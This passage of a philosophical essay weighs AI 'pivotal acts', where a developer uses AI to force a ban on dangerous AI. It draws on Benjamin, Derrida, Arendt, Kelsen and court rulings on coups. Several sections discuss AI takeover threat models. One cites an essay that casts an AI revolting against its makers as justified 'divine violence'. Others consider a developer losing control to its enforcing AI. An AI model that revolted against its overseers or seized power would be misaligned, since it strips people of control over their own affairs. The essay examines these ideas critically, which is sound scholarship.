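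He also gives a warning that applies even to someone who rejects both of these points. He says that people can recognise only mythic violence with certainty, because they cannot see the power of divine violence to purify. If the developer visibly gains power over others, we can therefore be fairly sure that it has founded law. If it doesn't, neither we nor the developer can conclude that the act was divine.

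The danger of people appointing themselves God's agents is practical as well as theoretical. In *Walter Benjamin and the Red Army Faction, Part 2*, Wohlfarth considers what the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, did or might have made of the essay. He asks what would stop revolutionary leaders from claiming to act for God, and answers with a short text in which Benjamin rejects theocracy as a political goal. The text shows what Benjamin believed, but it wouldn't restrain a reader who was already sure of being right. According to Wohlfarth, Derrida sees a parallel between Benjamin's "bloodless" violence and the Nazi gas chambers. Wohlfarth objects that Derrida gives no supporting evidence, which seems fair, but the comparison still shows that bloodlessness is no evidence of justice.

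Benjamin's remarks on the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" may be more useful to someone thinking of acting alone. He treats it as a guideline for people who have to struggle with it "in solitude" and, in exceptional cases, take responsibility for ignoring it, rather than as a verdict on a killing after the event. He also criticises the writer Kurt Hiller for ranking existence above a just existence. Benjamin calls this false if existence means only biological life, but says it contains a mighty truth if it means that the nonexistence of man would be more terrible than our failure, so far, to become just.

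A defender of pivotal acts can reasonably cite this last remark, because extinction would be the nonexistence of man. The remark supports the view that survival matters enormously, but it doesn't permit anyone to override everyone else to secure it. On Benjamin's account, a person who breaks the commandment has no advance permission and must bear the responsibility afterwards. That fits badly with the single strike, because a developer that disbands and disappears avoids the part of that responsibility that other people could hold it to.

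### Refusing to build

Benjamin thinks people sometimes settle conflicts without violence, by what he calls *pure means*. His political example comes from Georges Sorel, a French theorist of revolutionary trade unionism, who distinguished two kinds of general strike. In the political general strike, politicians use the workers to take over the state. The state loses none of its strength, and the workers merely change masters. In the proletarian general strike, the workers want to abolish the state, and they make no demands and draw up no programme. Benjamin calls the political strike law-founding and the proletarian one nonviolent, because the proletarian strikers won't return to work in exchange for concessions, but only once work has been completely transformed. He considers their strike nonviolent even if it throws the economy into chaos, since he thinks effects don't determine whether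 an act is violent.

If the researchers at all the leading AI companies stopped building more powerful systems, their refusal would fit the idea of pure means much better than an attack on hardware would. They would destroy nothing and withdraw only their own labour, and anyone who disagreed could carry on without them.

But the fit depends on what they ask for. If they promise to return once their employers adopt certain safety tests, Benjamin would call extortion what most of us would call an ordinary strike. If they demand that governments impose a moratorium, their refusal is closer to the political general strike, because success would strengthen the state. Only those who refuse ever to do this work again on anything like the present terms would clearly qualify. His category therefore excludes the kinds of refusal that seem most likely to produce an enforceable ban.

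It also matters who walks out. A doctors' strike in several German cities disgusted Benjamin, who thought it cruder and more immoral than the political general strike and compared it to a blockade. The people at an AI company who watch for intruders or monitor its systems' behaviour are in some ways like doctors. If they left while the systems kept running, they would abandon everyone who relied on their care. And if only the most cautious researchers refused, the less cautious would do the remaining work. Benjamin's rule that effects don't decide whether an act is violent is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to resign, though it may be sound as a definition.

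Derrida observed in 1989 that a general strike no longer needs large numbers of people, because cutting off a few vital services or infecting a well-chosen computer network would be enough. His observation separates these researchers from a lone developer, because a refusal by thousands of workers is at least evidence that thousands agree, since each of them could have gone to work. When a small team disables the machines, the result may look the same from outside, but it is evidence only of what the team wanted.

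Benjamin's other pure means are trust, courtesy and above all conversation. He admires conversation because nobody punishes lying in it, which he takes as a sign that force has no place there. He thinks people avoid violence largely because they fear everybody will lose by it, but that nations rarely see the larger dangers that could overwhelm both victor and vanquished. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a danger of this kind.

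By this standard, the American and Chinese agreement to exchange views on AI comes closer to Benjamin's ideal than MIRI's treaty. He held that every legal contract, however peacefully the parties sign it, ultimately creates a right to use force against whoever breaks it, and Article XII of the treaty makes this right explicit. An AI ban also depends on catching governments that lie about their chips, so it needs penalties for lying. Benjamin's pure means might help governments reach a ban, but they couldn't enforce it against a government that cheats.

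### Derrida's objection

The distinction between violence that founds law and violence that preserves it is central to Benjamin's essay, but Derrida argues that the two can't be kept separate. "A foundation is a promise," he writes, meaning that whoever founds a law is already asking people to repeat and maintain it. Each act of preserving a law also founds it again. He thinks Benjamin's own account of the police shows this, since the police found and preserve law at the same time.

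Suppose that a man puts a traffic cone outside his house to keep a parking space. If he means to do it only once, he hasn't made a rule. To make one, he must expect to put the cone out again tomorrow, or expect his neighbours to behave as if he had. So in founding the rule, he also calls for its upkeep.

If Derrida is right, any strike that founds a ban on dangerous AI leaves a prohibition that somebody has to maintain. This argument supports the claim that ending the danger takes a lasting power, and it doesn't depend on how quickly people could rebuild the chips.

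But the founder need not do the maintaining, and maintaining a rule need not take as much force as founding it. The socialists who took power in Germany in 1918 soon handed it to an elected assembly. An inspector who needs a judge's permission to enter a building is still using the force of law, as Derrida would insist, but she is not simply repeating the coup that may have founded the state. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of violence, but the difference can matter a great deal to the people subjected to them.

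Lichtenstein describes a related dispute over whether violence belongs to law as such. The philosopher Christoph Menke argues that it does, because law must always be imposed again on people who stand outside it. Daniel Loick and Andreas Fischer-Lescano reply that violence belongs to the political forms to which people have attached law, such as the sovereign state. Loick points to the law of Jewish communities in the diaspora, which he thinks did without coercion because no state stood behind it. If he is right, AI researchers could perhaps live under binding norms of their own without a new ruler. But imposing a ban on unwilling people requires coercion by definition, so none of the three test cases could rely on this kind of law.

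Derrida adds that people who found a state by force typically appeal to the new law that will justify them later. If they succeed, the new order supplies the ideas by which people judge its beginning, and in some cases nobody knows for generations whether the founding has succeeded. A developer whose ban lasted would have a similar advantage. Children who grew up under the ban would probably learn that it had saved the world, whether or not it had, from teachers who had learned the same thing.

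### Benjamin's hostility to parliaments

Benjamin despised the parliaments of his time. He thought they had forgotten the revolutionary force that created them and could produce only feeble compromises. Honneth finds this view astonishingly close to Schmitt's. Whittington replies that Benjamin and Schmitt wanted opposite things, since Schmitt blamed parliaments for weakening the power that could act in an emergency, whereas Benjamin was looking for a society that could settle its affairs peacefully, as private people often do.

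She is right about their aims, but Honneth's worry doesn't depend on those aims. A reader who learns from either man to despise compromise may not wait for Benjamin's peaceful society. The early case for pivotal acts also assumed that ordinary politics could not produce anything adequate, and people who believe this are likely to find slow, compromising institutions easy to dismiss.

Honneth also objects that Benjamin makes politics religious by detaching it from human purposes. Whittington thinks Benjamin used religious language as a tool for criticism and did not want to restore God's authority. Even on her reading, nobody can use divine violence as a political programme. The essay's account of how force becomes law and its description of police power remain useful without the theology.

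### A constitution for an AI

Some writers have already applied Benjamin to AI, though to a different problem. *AI and Constitutive Power* (Naked Punch, 2026) discusses the document that Anthropic calls a constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. It argues that Anthropic founded a legal order by force when it imposed the constitution on Claude, because the document cannot justify the act that established it. It compares this order to the constitution of a state, which a revolution can always overthrow, and suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might revolt for reasons outside the law. The essay presents such a revolt as Benjamin's divine violence.

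Anthropic's constitution differs from a pivotal act mainly in whom it binds. It governs the company's own product and leaves other developers and governments as free to decide about AI as before. A pivotal act takes that freedom away from people who already have governments, laws and plans of their own. It is also doubtful that training a model is *Gewalt* in the same sense. Niobe had a life and a will before the gods struck, whereas training helps to create whatever will the model has. The comparison would be stronger if a model already had settled aims and the company overrode them.

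The comparison between revolt and divine violence is also hasty. An AI that overthrew its makers and then ran the world would have founded a new order, so its revolt would be mythic violence in Benjamin's terms. It could be divine only if the AI founded no order afterwards, and Benjamin warns that we couldn't be certain even then.

Even so, the essay raises a problem for the standing ban. A developer would presumably enforce such a ban with a powerful AI acting on values and rules the developer gave it. If the writer is right that no constitution can reliably bind such a system, the developer might found the new order and then lose control of it to the AI.

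## Arendt on founding by force and founding by agreement

Benjamin believed that force stands behind every legal order. His friend Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), who escaped from Nazi Germany in 1933 and later edited his essays for American readers, thought he was wrong about what holds a political community together. She knew that revolutions are usually violent, but believed that only people acting together by agreement can found anything lasting. Her work therefore contains a direct objection to founding an order with machines. She also saw that machines might one day prove part of her theory wrong.

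### Power needs people, violence needs tools

Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, complained that political theorists used "power" and "violence" almost interchangeably. Max Weber defined the state by its claim to legitimate violence, and Mao said that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. If power is only violence, it is hard to say how a policeman's order differs from a gunman's.

Arendt gave "power" and "violence" separate meanings. Power is the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does, so a president is "in power" because a number of people let her act in their name. Violence depends on tools, which multiply the strength of whoever uses them. The extreme form of power is everybody against one person, while the extreme form of violence is one person against everybody, which is impossible without weapons.

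Governments always have better weapons than crowds, but this helps them only while their soldiers obey. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the arms changed hands within hours. When students and workers paralysed France in 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals in Germany. Arendt thought he was looking for support, not obedience, and had to make concessions to get it. Bernstein's *Violence* describes how the Danes defied the Nazi plan to deport Denmark's Jews by refusing to cooperate, warning the Jews to hide, and taking them to Sweden in fishing boats.

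Arendt thought Gandhi's movement would have ended in massacre if it had faced Hitler or Stalin instead of the British. She argued that violence can destroy power and make people obey instantly, but can't create power.

By these definitions, the standing ban rests on violence, or at least on tools, because it works through machines and needs few people's support. But the developer's own team does have power in Arendt's sense, because its thousand members trust one another enough to plan such a thing. In *On Revolution*, Arendt (1963) laments that outside America this mutual confidence had been a principle of organised action only among conspirators. The team's members would be acting together, but they would have no such relationship with anyone else.

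### Justified, but never legitimate

Arendt held that violence can be justifiable but never legitimate. A government whose legitimacy is challenged appeals to the past, to how its people first came together, while a person justifying an act appeals to the future goal it serves. Similarly, stopping a flood may justify breaking a neighbour's lock without giving you a right to keep the key. Arendt adds that a justification becomes less plausible the further away its goal is. Nobody objects to self-defence, because the danger is present and the goal is immediate.

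Arbital's definition of a pivotal act refers to effects a billion years later. Taken literally, this would make the justification for a pivotal act very weak by Arendt's standard.

But Arendt distrusted distant goals because she thought nobody can reliably predict the results of human action, not because she thought the future unimportant. Forecasters extend present trends by assuming that nobody will do anything unexpected, and people constantly do. Extinction is an exception. If everyone dies, nobody is left to do anything unexpected, so we can say quite confidently that no humans will be alive a billion years later. Almost all the uncertainty is in the near future, about whether somebody will build an AI that kills everyone and whether the pivotal act would prevent it.

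A defender can reply that the catastrophe may be near, and that the billion years only measure what we would lose. A woman who pushes a child out of the path of a lorry has a goal one second away, even if the child then lives for eighty years.

This is a good reply, but a pivotal act has to come before the danger is visible. If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence that was visibly attacking people would already have won. The defender must therefore claim that the danger is immediate while acting before others can see it. We don't normally let a man who thinks his neighbour is an arsonist attack him for buying petrol. But a rule that makes us wait for a visible danger is useless if the danger gives no warning, and Arendt didn't consider such a case. Bernstein complains that she never worked out the conditions that justify violence.

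Arendt said that violence is rational only for short-term goals. A riot may win a reform that a university president has put off. But if violence doesn't succeed quickly, people get used to it, and the most likely result is a more violent world. The single strike has a short-term goal, since it would delay AI until people rebuilt the chips. Each shutdown under the standing ban also has a short-term goal, which is to stop a particular cluster. But no number of such shutdowns justifies the developer's position as permanent enforcer, because that position depends on a goal with no end date.

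Arendt also disliked how the strategists of her time reasoned about nuclear war. She noticed that they would treat a hypothesis as a "fact" after a few paragraphs and then base further facts on it, until everyone forgot that it was all speculation. Arguments for and against pivotal acts are both vulnerable to this. A supporter may treat a guess about the lead developer's head start as a deadline, and an opponent may treat a hope that regulation will arrive in time as a plan.

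Arendt suspected both sides of the nuclear debate of bad faith. She thought people who said "better dead than red" privately expected many to survive a war, and people who said "better red than dead" privately expected slavery to be bearable. Something similar probably happens in the debate over pivotal acts. A person who would accept a developer's rule to avoid extinction may be picturing a mild ruler, and a person who would rather risk extinction may not really expect to die. Arendt did think that risking the human species for freedom is very different from risking one's own life for it, which is a point in the defender's favour.

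### Whether machines can replace supporters

Arendt wrote, "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed." Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave owners, though outnumbered, kept control by organising to protect one another. She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which could conceivably let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. An author she cited expected such robots to make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. He was wrong about the date, but her exception does identify the weak point in her theory.

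If an AI replaced human cooperation, her claim would no longer be true of what rulers can do, since a tyrant who needs no army doesn't depend on its loyalty. A ban on certain machines is also unusually easy to mechanise, because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. A king who wants taxes, harvests or cathedrals depends on people who can do what he asks slowly or badly.

The developer might still depend on somebody. Its machines would need electricity and spare parts, and the people who supply these could refuse, unless the developer had automated their jobs too. If the AI itself could refuse, the developer would need its support much as a dictator needs the support of his secret police. Arendt's claim would then hold again, but with the AI in place of human supporters.

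By Arendt's definitions, such a ruler would still have only violence and no power. That is little comfort to the people living under the ruler, but it matters for legitimacy, which she derived from people's first coming together. Under a standing ban, they never did. So on her account, even a century of perfect obedience would not make the ban more legitimate.

Arendt called it *terror* when violence has destroyed all power and remains in control. The standing ban would not go that far, since parliaments, unions and churches could carry on. But terror breaks up every organised group because people who organise can resist, and an enforcer of the ban would have reason to do the same to any team of chip engineers working together in secret.

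An automatic device that outlived its makers would be a different sort of tyranny. Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it perhaps the most tyrannical form of government, because nobody is left who can answer for what happens. The large modern offices she had in mind at least have staff who can hear a complaint, whereas a device whose developer had disbanded would have none.

### Liberation and founding

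In *On Revolution*, Arendt distinguishes liberation, the removal of oppression, from freedom, by which she means taking part in public affairs. People need liberation first, but it doesn't lead to freedom by itself, and she considers nothing more futile than a rebellion that isn't followed by a constitution. She blames historians for dwelling on the uprising, which makes a better story than the work of writing a constitution.

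Arendt counted even freedom from fear as a negative liberty, a protection rather than a share in government. So even if the single strike worked perfectly, it would give people only the lesser good, protection from a danger for a while. It would found nothing, because nobody who lacked a say over AI before the strike would have one afterwards.

The American rebels avoided this outcome partly by luck. John Dickinson, one of their leaders, had feared that victory would lead to many quarrelling states and eventually a conqueror. But all thirteen colonies started writing constitutions around the time they declared independence, so there was hardly a gap between the war and the founding. A single strike would leave such a gap unless governments had already agreed on what to do next.

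Arendt thought the French did worse largely because so many of them were desperately poor, and hungry people could not wait for a constitution. By inference, her argument should worry anyone who hopes to use a strike to gain time for building better institutions. Fear of extinction is at least as urgent as hunger, and people who act from it will find it easy to postpone founding those institutions.

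Arendt also thought that ruling over others takes away the ruler's own freedom. In the Greek city-states, free citizens lived together as equals, with no division between rulers and ruled. Like his subjects, a tyrant was not free, because he had destroyed the company of equals in which he could have been free. The Greeks thought it typical of a tyrant to impose laws that did not bind him, as a developer would if it forbade everyone's powerful AI except its own.

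A defender might compare the developer to the Greek lawgiver, who could be a foreigner invited by the city and whose work, like building the city wall, came before politics. Perhaps the developer would only be building the wall inside which humanity could safely argue about everything else. But the developer, unlike the lawgiver, has not been invited. Arendt also stresses that the lawgiver stood outside the community and not above it, whereas the developer would be above it and armed.

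### The founders' missing authority

The founders of a state write the constitution that determines who may make law, but no constitution has given them the authority to write it. Arendt calls this a vicious circle. She adds a second one, which is that ordinary laws seem to need a higher law to make them valid, and that higher law would need a source as well.

Sieyès's solution was to place the nation's will above all law. Arendt thought this merely put the nation in the king's place. The will of a multitude changes constantly, so anything founded on it is unstable, and France went through fourteen constitutions between 1789 and 1875. That will is also easy to manipulate, and Napoleon could announce to applause that he was the constituent power. An AI developer who said it was carrying out the will of humanity would be making much the same claim.

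Ackerman (2013) reads *On Revolution* partly as a quarrel with Schmitt, who also thought of constituent power as a single will. Arendt made only one note in the back of her copy of *The Concept of the Political*, "checks & balances – 43", and checks and balances were her main alternative to a single will. She followed the French philosopher Montesquieu, who thought that only power can stop power. Laws alone can't reliably do so, because those who have power can abolish them. This is a reason to doubt any developer that promises to limit itself by adopting a charter. The charter would need another power behind it, and the developer's whole advantage lies in having no rival.

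In her account, the Americans hardly faced the circle. The colonies had been running towns, counties and assemblies for generations. When they broke with Britain, they lost their governors but kept their assemblies and their agreements with one another. The delegates who drafted the new constitutions took their authority from these bodies, so no one had to create a people from nothing. James Madison understood that a federal government that abolished the states would destroy the source of its own authority.

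### A promise made on a ship

In November 1620 the *Mayflower* reached the coast of North America, north of the area the Pilgrims' permit covered. Some passengers were threatening to do as they pleased. Before settling, forty-one men signed a short agreement to combine into a "civil Body Politick" and obey the laws it would make. Arendt was struck that people who plainly feared one another were also so confident they could bind themselves by agreement, without a king's permission or police to enforce it.

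Colonists in Connecticut did something similar in 1639. A royal charter in 1662 only confirmed the government they had already set up, so the state could adopt that charter almost unchanged in 1776, when it no longer had a king.

Arendt distinguishes two agreements that people often confuse under the name "social contract". In one, equals make promises to each other, and everyone can do more than before. In the other, each person separately gives up strength to a ruler in return for protection. Only the first creates power in her sense. In the second, the subjects are isolated and helpless until they decide to change rulers.

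The standing ban offers the second kind of bargain, protection in return for submission, but nobody is asked whether they accept it. MIRI's draft treaty contains both kinds. The United States and China make a promise as equals, while everyone else does little more than consent.

A better coalition would look more like Madison's federation, which he thought had created a new source of power without draining the states of theirs. This fits AI quite well, because no government can end the danger by restraining only its own companies, but governments acting together perhaps could. The agreement would give them a power that none of them has alone, so none would have to surrender it. Even so, Arendt did not expect promises between states to hold under present conditions. She quoted Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words, and thought states would still settle their disputes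 by war in the end as long as they claimed unlimited power in foreign affairs. They would have to drop that claim to make an agreement on AI.

Even among friends, promises can create power but can't make it last beyond the people who made them. To last, a state needs what Arendt calls authority, which people recognise without being forced or persuaded. The revolutionaries looked for a divine source of authority. Robespierre staged a festival for a Supreme Being, and Jefferson appealed to "nature's God".

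Arendt thought they were looking in the wrong place, because the authority comes from the act of founding itself. The way founders begin supplies a principle for the people who come later. The Americans began by deliberating and making promises, and their descendants renew the founding when they amend the constitution or appeal to it. This breaks the circle, because founders need no outside authority, only a way of beginning that others can take up.

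If that is right, how a pivotal act is carried out matters for as long as its results last. A founding by surprise attack would also establish a principle, roughly that whoever has the strongest machine may decide for everyone if they are sure enough of being right. The developer's successors or its enemies could then adopt that principle.

### Signing for a people who do not exist yet

Derrida opened a 1976 lecture at the University of Virginia with remarks on the Declaration of Independence. As Daniel Matthews explains in *Declarations of Independence* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), Derrida asked who had actually signed it. The delegates signed in the name of the "good people" they represented. But before the signing, no independent people existed to authorise them, so in Derrida's words, "the signature invents the signer."

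Derrida drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had studied sentences that do things as well as describe them. When a registrar says "I pronounce you married", she makes it true. The Declaration has to describe the people as already free, because only a free people could authorise it, and at the same time make them free. Derrida thought its force depended on leaving undecided whether it described their freedom or created it.

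Arendt could answer that the townships and assemblies already existed, so the signers did represent somebody, even if it was not yet one American people. They were making a nation out of thirteen organised colonies.

Nobody has organised humanity in this way, so the developer would have to make a much larger leap. It might still cite Derrida and argue that if every founder signs for a people who do not exist yet, a developer can sign for humanity. Part of the answer is in Austin's example. A registrar's words have no effect if she says them in a play, or if everyone treats her as an impostor. The Declaration also needed other people to accept it, and it would have failed if colonists, soldiers and foreign governments had ignored it. The developer could publish a declaration too, but its ban would take effect whether or not anyone believed the declaration.

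In Critical Legal Thinking, Matthews argues that "the people" can never be fully present or defined, so there is no safe place from which to look back and judge a founding. This conclusion is awkward for both the developer and its critics. Matthews doesn't think it makes politics pointless. He wants the question of who "we" are to stay open, and thinks the people have power because no one can close it. On this view, no one could ever declare a pivotal act legitimate once and for all, and a developer who claimed that history had settled the matter would be trying to close the question.

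Honig (1991), in *Declarations of independence*, compares Arendt's and Derrida's readings of the Declaration of Independence. Arendt liked the words "We hold these truths", since holding something together is a kind of agreement. She rejected the claim that the truths are self-evident, because a self-evident truth compels people whether they agree or not. Honig thinks Arendt dismissed this side of the text too easily, and that Derrida better understood that modern politics needs such absolute claims but cannot justify them.

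For a developer, the self-evident truth would be that humanity must survive. Arendt would instinctively distrust it, which seems half right. Almost everybody agrees that humanity should survive. The trouble starts when someone treats this as agreement with the rest of the argument, including the claims that AI is about to kill us and that this developer should be the one to prevent it. If Honig is right that no founder can avoid appealing to something beyond dispute, we can hardly blame the developer for doing so, but we can ask whether the appeal leaves anyone able to dispute what follows.

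### The people outside the promise

Arendt describes the land where the Pilgrims arrived as an "untrod wilderness". They built their town on the site of a Wampanoag village whose inhabitants had died in an epidemic a few years earlier. The Connecticut colonists who adopted their own covenant in 1639 had gone to war against the Pequot in 1637 and killed hundreds in a single morning. No woman signed the compact on the *Mayflower*. By 1776 about a fifth of the people in the colonies were slaves. The Declaration's list of grievances calls the native peoples "merciless Indian Savages".

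*To declare, to proclaim*, a French article on Derrida, raises the objection by asking how every life can count, and not only the life of the white man who signed for a "so-called 'free people'".

This damages Arendt's story more than a few missing names would, because it suggests that the colonists kept their promises to one another partly by taking land and labour from people to whom they had promised nothing, or with whom they broke their treaties. Founding by agreement and founding by force then no longer look like alternatives, since the same event was an agreement among the people it included and force against the people it excluded. Those excluded also included many white colonists, as tens of thousands who stayed loyal to the king had to leave.

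Arendt knew about some of this. She called slavery a crime on which American society rested, and later acknowledged that the original agreement had never included black people. She could also point out that excluded people were able to use the founders' words. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in 1852 what the Fourth of July meant to a slave, and used the Declaration's principles to condemn the country. A promise can turn out to cover more people than its makers intended, but a detection system gives the people it excludes no such words to appeal to.

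The coalition ban faces the same objection, since an outsider would experience only its enforcement, however well the members kept their promises to each other. The comparison is inexact because the colonists wanted the land, whereas the coalition would want safety for everyone, including outsiders.

### A constitutional moment

A 2025 essay uses a thought experiment to set out a way of thinking about AI that starts from agreement. Ten million aliens crash on Earth and can't leave. They are enough like us to live alongside us, but their needs, values and abilities are different, so humans and aliens would have to work out new terms for living together. The writer calls this a constitutional moment, when a society must renegotiate its most basic rules, and thinks AI is bringing one about. These rules include laws, unwritten norms and ideas about what a good life is.

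The writer's three reasons are that AI will affect almost every part of life, may spread unusually fast, and may concentrate power. The third is close to Arendt's thinking. Leaders now need millions of people to interpret their orders, work and fight. This gives ordinary people some hold over them, which AI could remove.

Unlike the case for a pivotal act, the essay holds that people have to make these rules together. The writer mostly doubts that moral truths exist independently of us, and so thinks there is no correct answer for an expert or a machine to look up. Even if there were one, the writer argues, people would suffer from having it imposed on them and would feel alienated from their own society. On this view, a developer who got every value right would still have done something wrong by skipping the discussion.

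The essay isn't about pivotal acts, but a defender of them could draw on it. According to the essay, limited impositions may be permissible, especially if they protect people's basic needs, and a ban that prevented extinction while leaving everything else open might be one of these. But the aliens are supposed to take part in the discussion, and a permanent ban on powerful AI would rule out their arrival in advance. A temporary halt that the participants could lift would fit the essay better.

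The remaining difficulty is time, because the writer expects the renegotiation to take years or decades. The writer would be extremely surprised if AI matched human experts at every intellectual task by 2030, though five years would still be too short to prepare. Yudkowsky expects the world's AI developers to be much less patient. The Pilgrims show that frightened people can reach an agreement quickly, but they were forty-one men on one ship who had to live in the same town afterwards.

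## When courts accept a successful seizure of power as law

Courts usually stayed open after a seizure of power, and eventually someone facing a prison sentence or a tax bill asked the judges whether the new ruler's orders were law. Under the old constitution the new ruler was a criminal, so it gave judges no basis for upholding those orders. Several judges turned instead to Hans Kelsen's basic norm.

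### Kelsen's basic norm

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen asks why a hanging is an execution and not a murder. A court ordered it under a criminal law, which a legislature passed using a power that the constitution gave it. That constitution may owe its validity to an older one, but eventually we reach a first constitution that nobody had legal authority to make. Kelsen thinks no fact can make this first constitution valid, because what people ought to do doesn't follow from what they do. Anyone who calls the hanging lawful must therefore presuppose a rule that nobody enacted, roughly that people ought to behave as the constitution prescribes. Kelsen calls this rule the basic norm.

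Kelsen uses "revolution" for any change of constitution by means the existing constitution doesn't allow, whether a crowd, a few officers or the government itself carries it out. If officials and the public generally follow the new constitution, lawyers begin to presuppose a new basic norm, and the revolutionaries become lawmakers. If the revolution fails, the old basic norm remains and they are guilty of high treason.

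Kelsen holds that effectiveness is a condition of law's validity but not the reason for it, a qualification that some judges missed. A man must eat to stay alive, but life is not the same thing as eating. Similarly, a legal order loses its validity when people stop obeying it, but their obedience doesn't explain why anyone ought to obey.

### Hart, Kant and Hume

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated the highest rule of a legal system as a fact about how officials behave, not something lawyers need to presuppose. British judges and ministers treat what Parliament enacts as law, and they criticise colleagues who don't. Hart called this shared standard a *rule of recognition*. On his account, a legal system exists when people generally obey its rules, even if only out of fear, and officials accept the standard that identifies those rules. After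 a coup, then, what the law is depends on the standard officials accept, and while they disagree the question may have no answer.

Immanuel Kant, unlike Kelsen and Hart, meant to tell people whether to obey a successful usurper. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he held that no constitution can give the people a right to resist its highest authority, because they would then be the highest authority themselves. But he also held that once a revolution has succeeded, its unlawful beginning doesn't release anyone from the duty to obey the new government. He thought that almost any public legal order was better than a condition in which each person judges his own case. In his view, a deposed king still has the right to try to win back his throne, since the people who removed him acted unjustly.

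In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume observed that nearly every government on record began in usurpation or conquest. People obey at first because they must, and later out of habit. Their obligation grows gradually, so no one can name the day it began. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume added that people later extend the right to rule back to the founder. He thought Hugh Capet, who took the French crown in 987, seemed a more lawful ruler than Cromwell because Capet's descendants were still on the throne.

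A judge who follows Kant can accept a new ruler as soon as the fighting stops, but one who follows Hume has to wait. The judges in the following cases disagreed widely about how long to wait.

### When success was enough

In *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), the Supreme Court of Pakistan accepted a seizure of power as law twenty days after it happened. Under an old frontier regulation, a council of elders had found Dosso and others guilty in a murder case, and a Deputy Commissioner had sentenced them to prison. They objected that this denied them the equal treatment promised by the 1956 constitution, and a lower court agreed. But on 7 October 1958, before the final appeal, President Iskander Mirza annulled the constitution and declared martial law.

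On 27 October Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, following Kelsen, held that an abrupt political change outside the constitution is a revolution, and that the "essential condition" for deciding whether it has destroyed the constitution is "the efficacy of the change". Mirza's change had clearly succeeded, so the prisoners had lost their constitutional rights. That evening Ayub Khan, the general Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza from office.

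Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm*, explains why the theory appeals in a crisis. Because Kelsen separates law from morality, a judge who follows him cannot make a value judgment about how a new order came about, which was convenient for a court with soldiers in the streets outside.

The next case arose in Uganda, where the prime minister, Milton Obote, announced on 22 February 1966 that he had taken over all the powers of government. By April the National Assembly had replaced the 1962 constitution with one that made him executive president. In May the army stormed the palace of the king of Buganda, whom Obote had removed as president, and the king fled abroad. Michael Matovu, a county chief from Buganda, then challenged his detention.

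In *Uganda v Commissioner of Prisons, ex parte Matovu* (1967), the High Court of Uganda admitted that Obote had seized power by force and had deliberately departed from the constitution's procedures. The judges called this a "victorious revolution in law" and upheld the new constitution because the government was well established and had no rival. Oloka-Onyango's lecture at Makerere University, *Ghosts & the Law* (2015), describes the decision as a ghost that still haunts Ugandan courts through the doctrine that judges should keep out of political questions.

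### Two governments at once

On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's white minority government declared the British colony of Southern Rhodesia independent. The British governor dismissed Smith and his ministers, who ignored him. He also told the judges to carry on with their normal tasks, so they were still working for the British Crown in a country that Smith controlled.

Five days before Rhodesia declared independence in November 1965, its government lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers. Those powers lapsed in February 1966, and Ian Smith's ministers kept him in prison under new regulations that they no longer had authority to make. His wife sued. The first judges to hear the case found the government unlawful, but enforced its regulations because the country would otherwise have had no working law. On appeal, Chief Justice Beadle held that the government was not yet firmly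 enough established to be lawful, but that because it was in actual control, it could do whatever its lawful predecessor could have done. Justice Fieldsend objected that a court created by a constitution has no power to recognise any government except the one appointed under it.

On appeal in 1968, the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Britain's colonies, ruled the detention illegal. Lord Reid accepted the outcomes of the Pakistan and Uganda cases, though not all the reasoning. He thought the new governments there had won outright, whereas Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia. He argued that if a usurper became lawful while the ousted government was still fighting back, the lawful government would become a rebel for defending its own rights.

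Smith's government didn't release Madzimbamuto. *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* describes *R. v. Ndhlovu*, in which the Rhodesian judges rejected the ruling from London. They reasoned that leaving office might cause chaos, that they could not stay without going along with Smith's illegal acts, and that Smith's government must therefore now be the lawful one. Smith had won in the sense that matters to Hart, because the officials had changed sides. His government's legal status had not changed outside the country. *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* reports that an English court later refused to recognise a divorce because Smith's government had appointed the judge who granted it, so a couple could be divorced under Rhodesian law but still married under English law. Britain briefly regained control in December 1979, shortly before the country became independent as Zimbabwe.

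### Acceptance that fear did not produce

Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* in 1972. General Yahya Khan had taken power in 1969 and set aside the 1962 constitution. Asma Jilani asked the courts to free her father, whom Yahya's government had detained under a martial law regulation. According to the opening summary in *Asma Jilani Case* (2024), an online copy of the judgment, martial law gives an army commander no power to abolish the fundamental law, and his oath binds him to defend it. The court called Yahya a usurper and held that Munir had mistaken a theory about law for a legal rule.

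The judgment took only limited courage, because Yahya had already fallen after losing the war in which Bangladesh became independent. When another general, Zia ul-Haq, took power in 1977, the same court upheld his martial law as a necessity. Zia had promised elections within ninety days but held none until 1985.

In Grenada, men charged with murdering the revolutionary leader Maurice Bishop argued that the court trying them was illegal because Bishop had created it after his 1979 coup. Judge Haynes proposed four conditions for recognising a revolutionary government: it has no rival, people generally obey it, they obey out of real support rather than fear, and it is not oppressive and undemocratic. He warned that if courts required less, ambitious officers would learn that a few years in power would make them lawful. He didn't think the evidence proved popular support for Bishop, so he let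 the trial go ahead on grounds of necessity instead.

The Fiji Court of Appeal set out the fullest version of the test in *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001). On 19 May 2000, George Speight and a group of armed men took Fiji's prime minister and other politicians hostage in parliament. Ten days later the head of the armed forces, Commodore Bainimarama, took control and declared the 1997 constitution abolished. The hostages were released in July, but his interim government stayed in power. Chandrika Prasad, a citizen who had never held office under the constitution, asked the courts to declare that the constitution was still in force.

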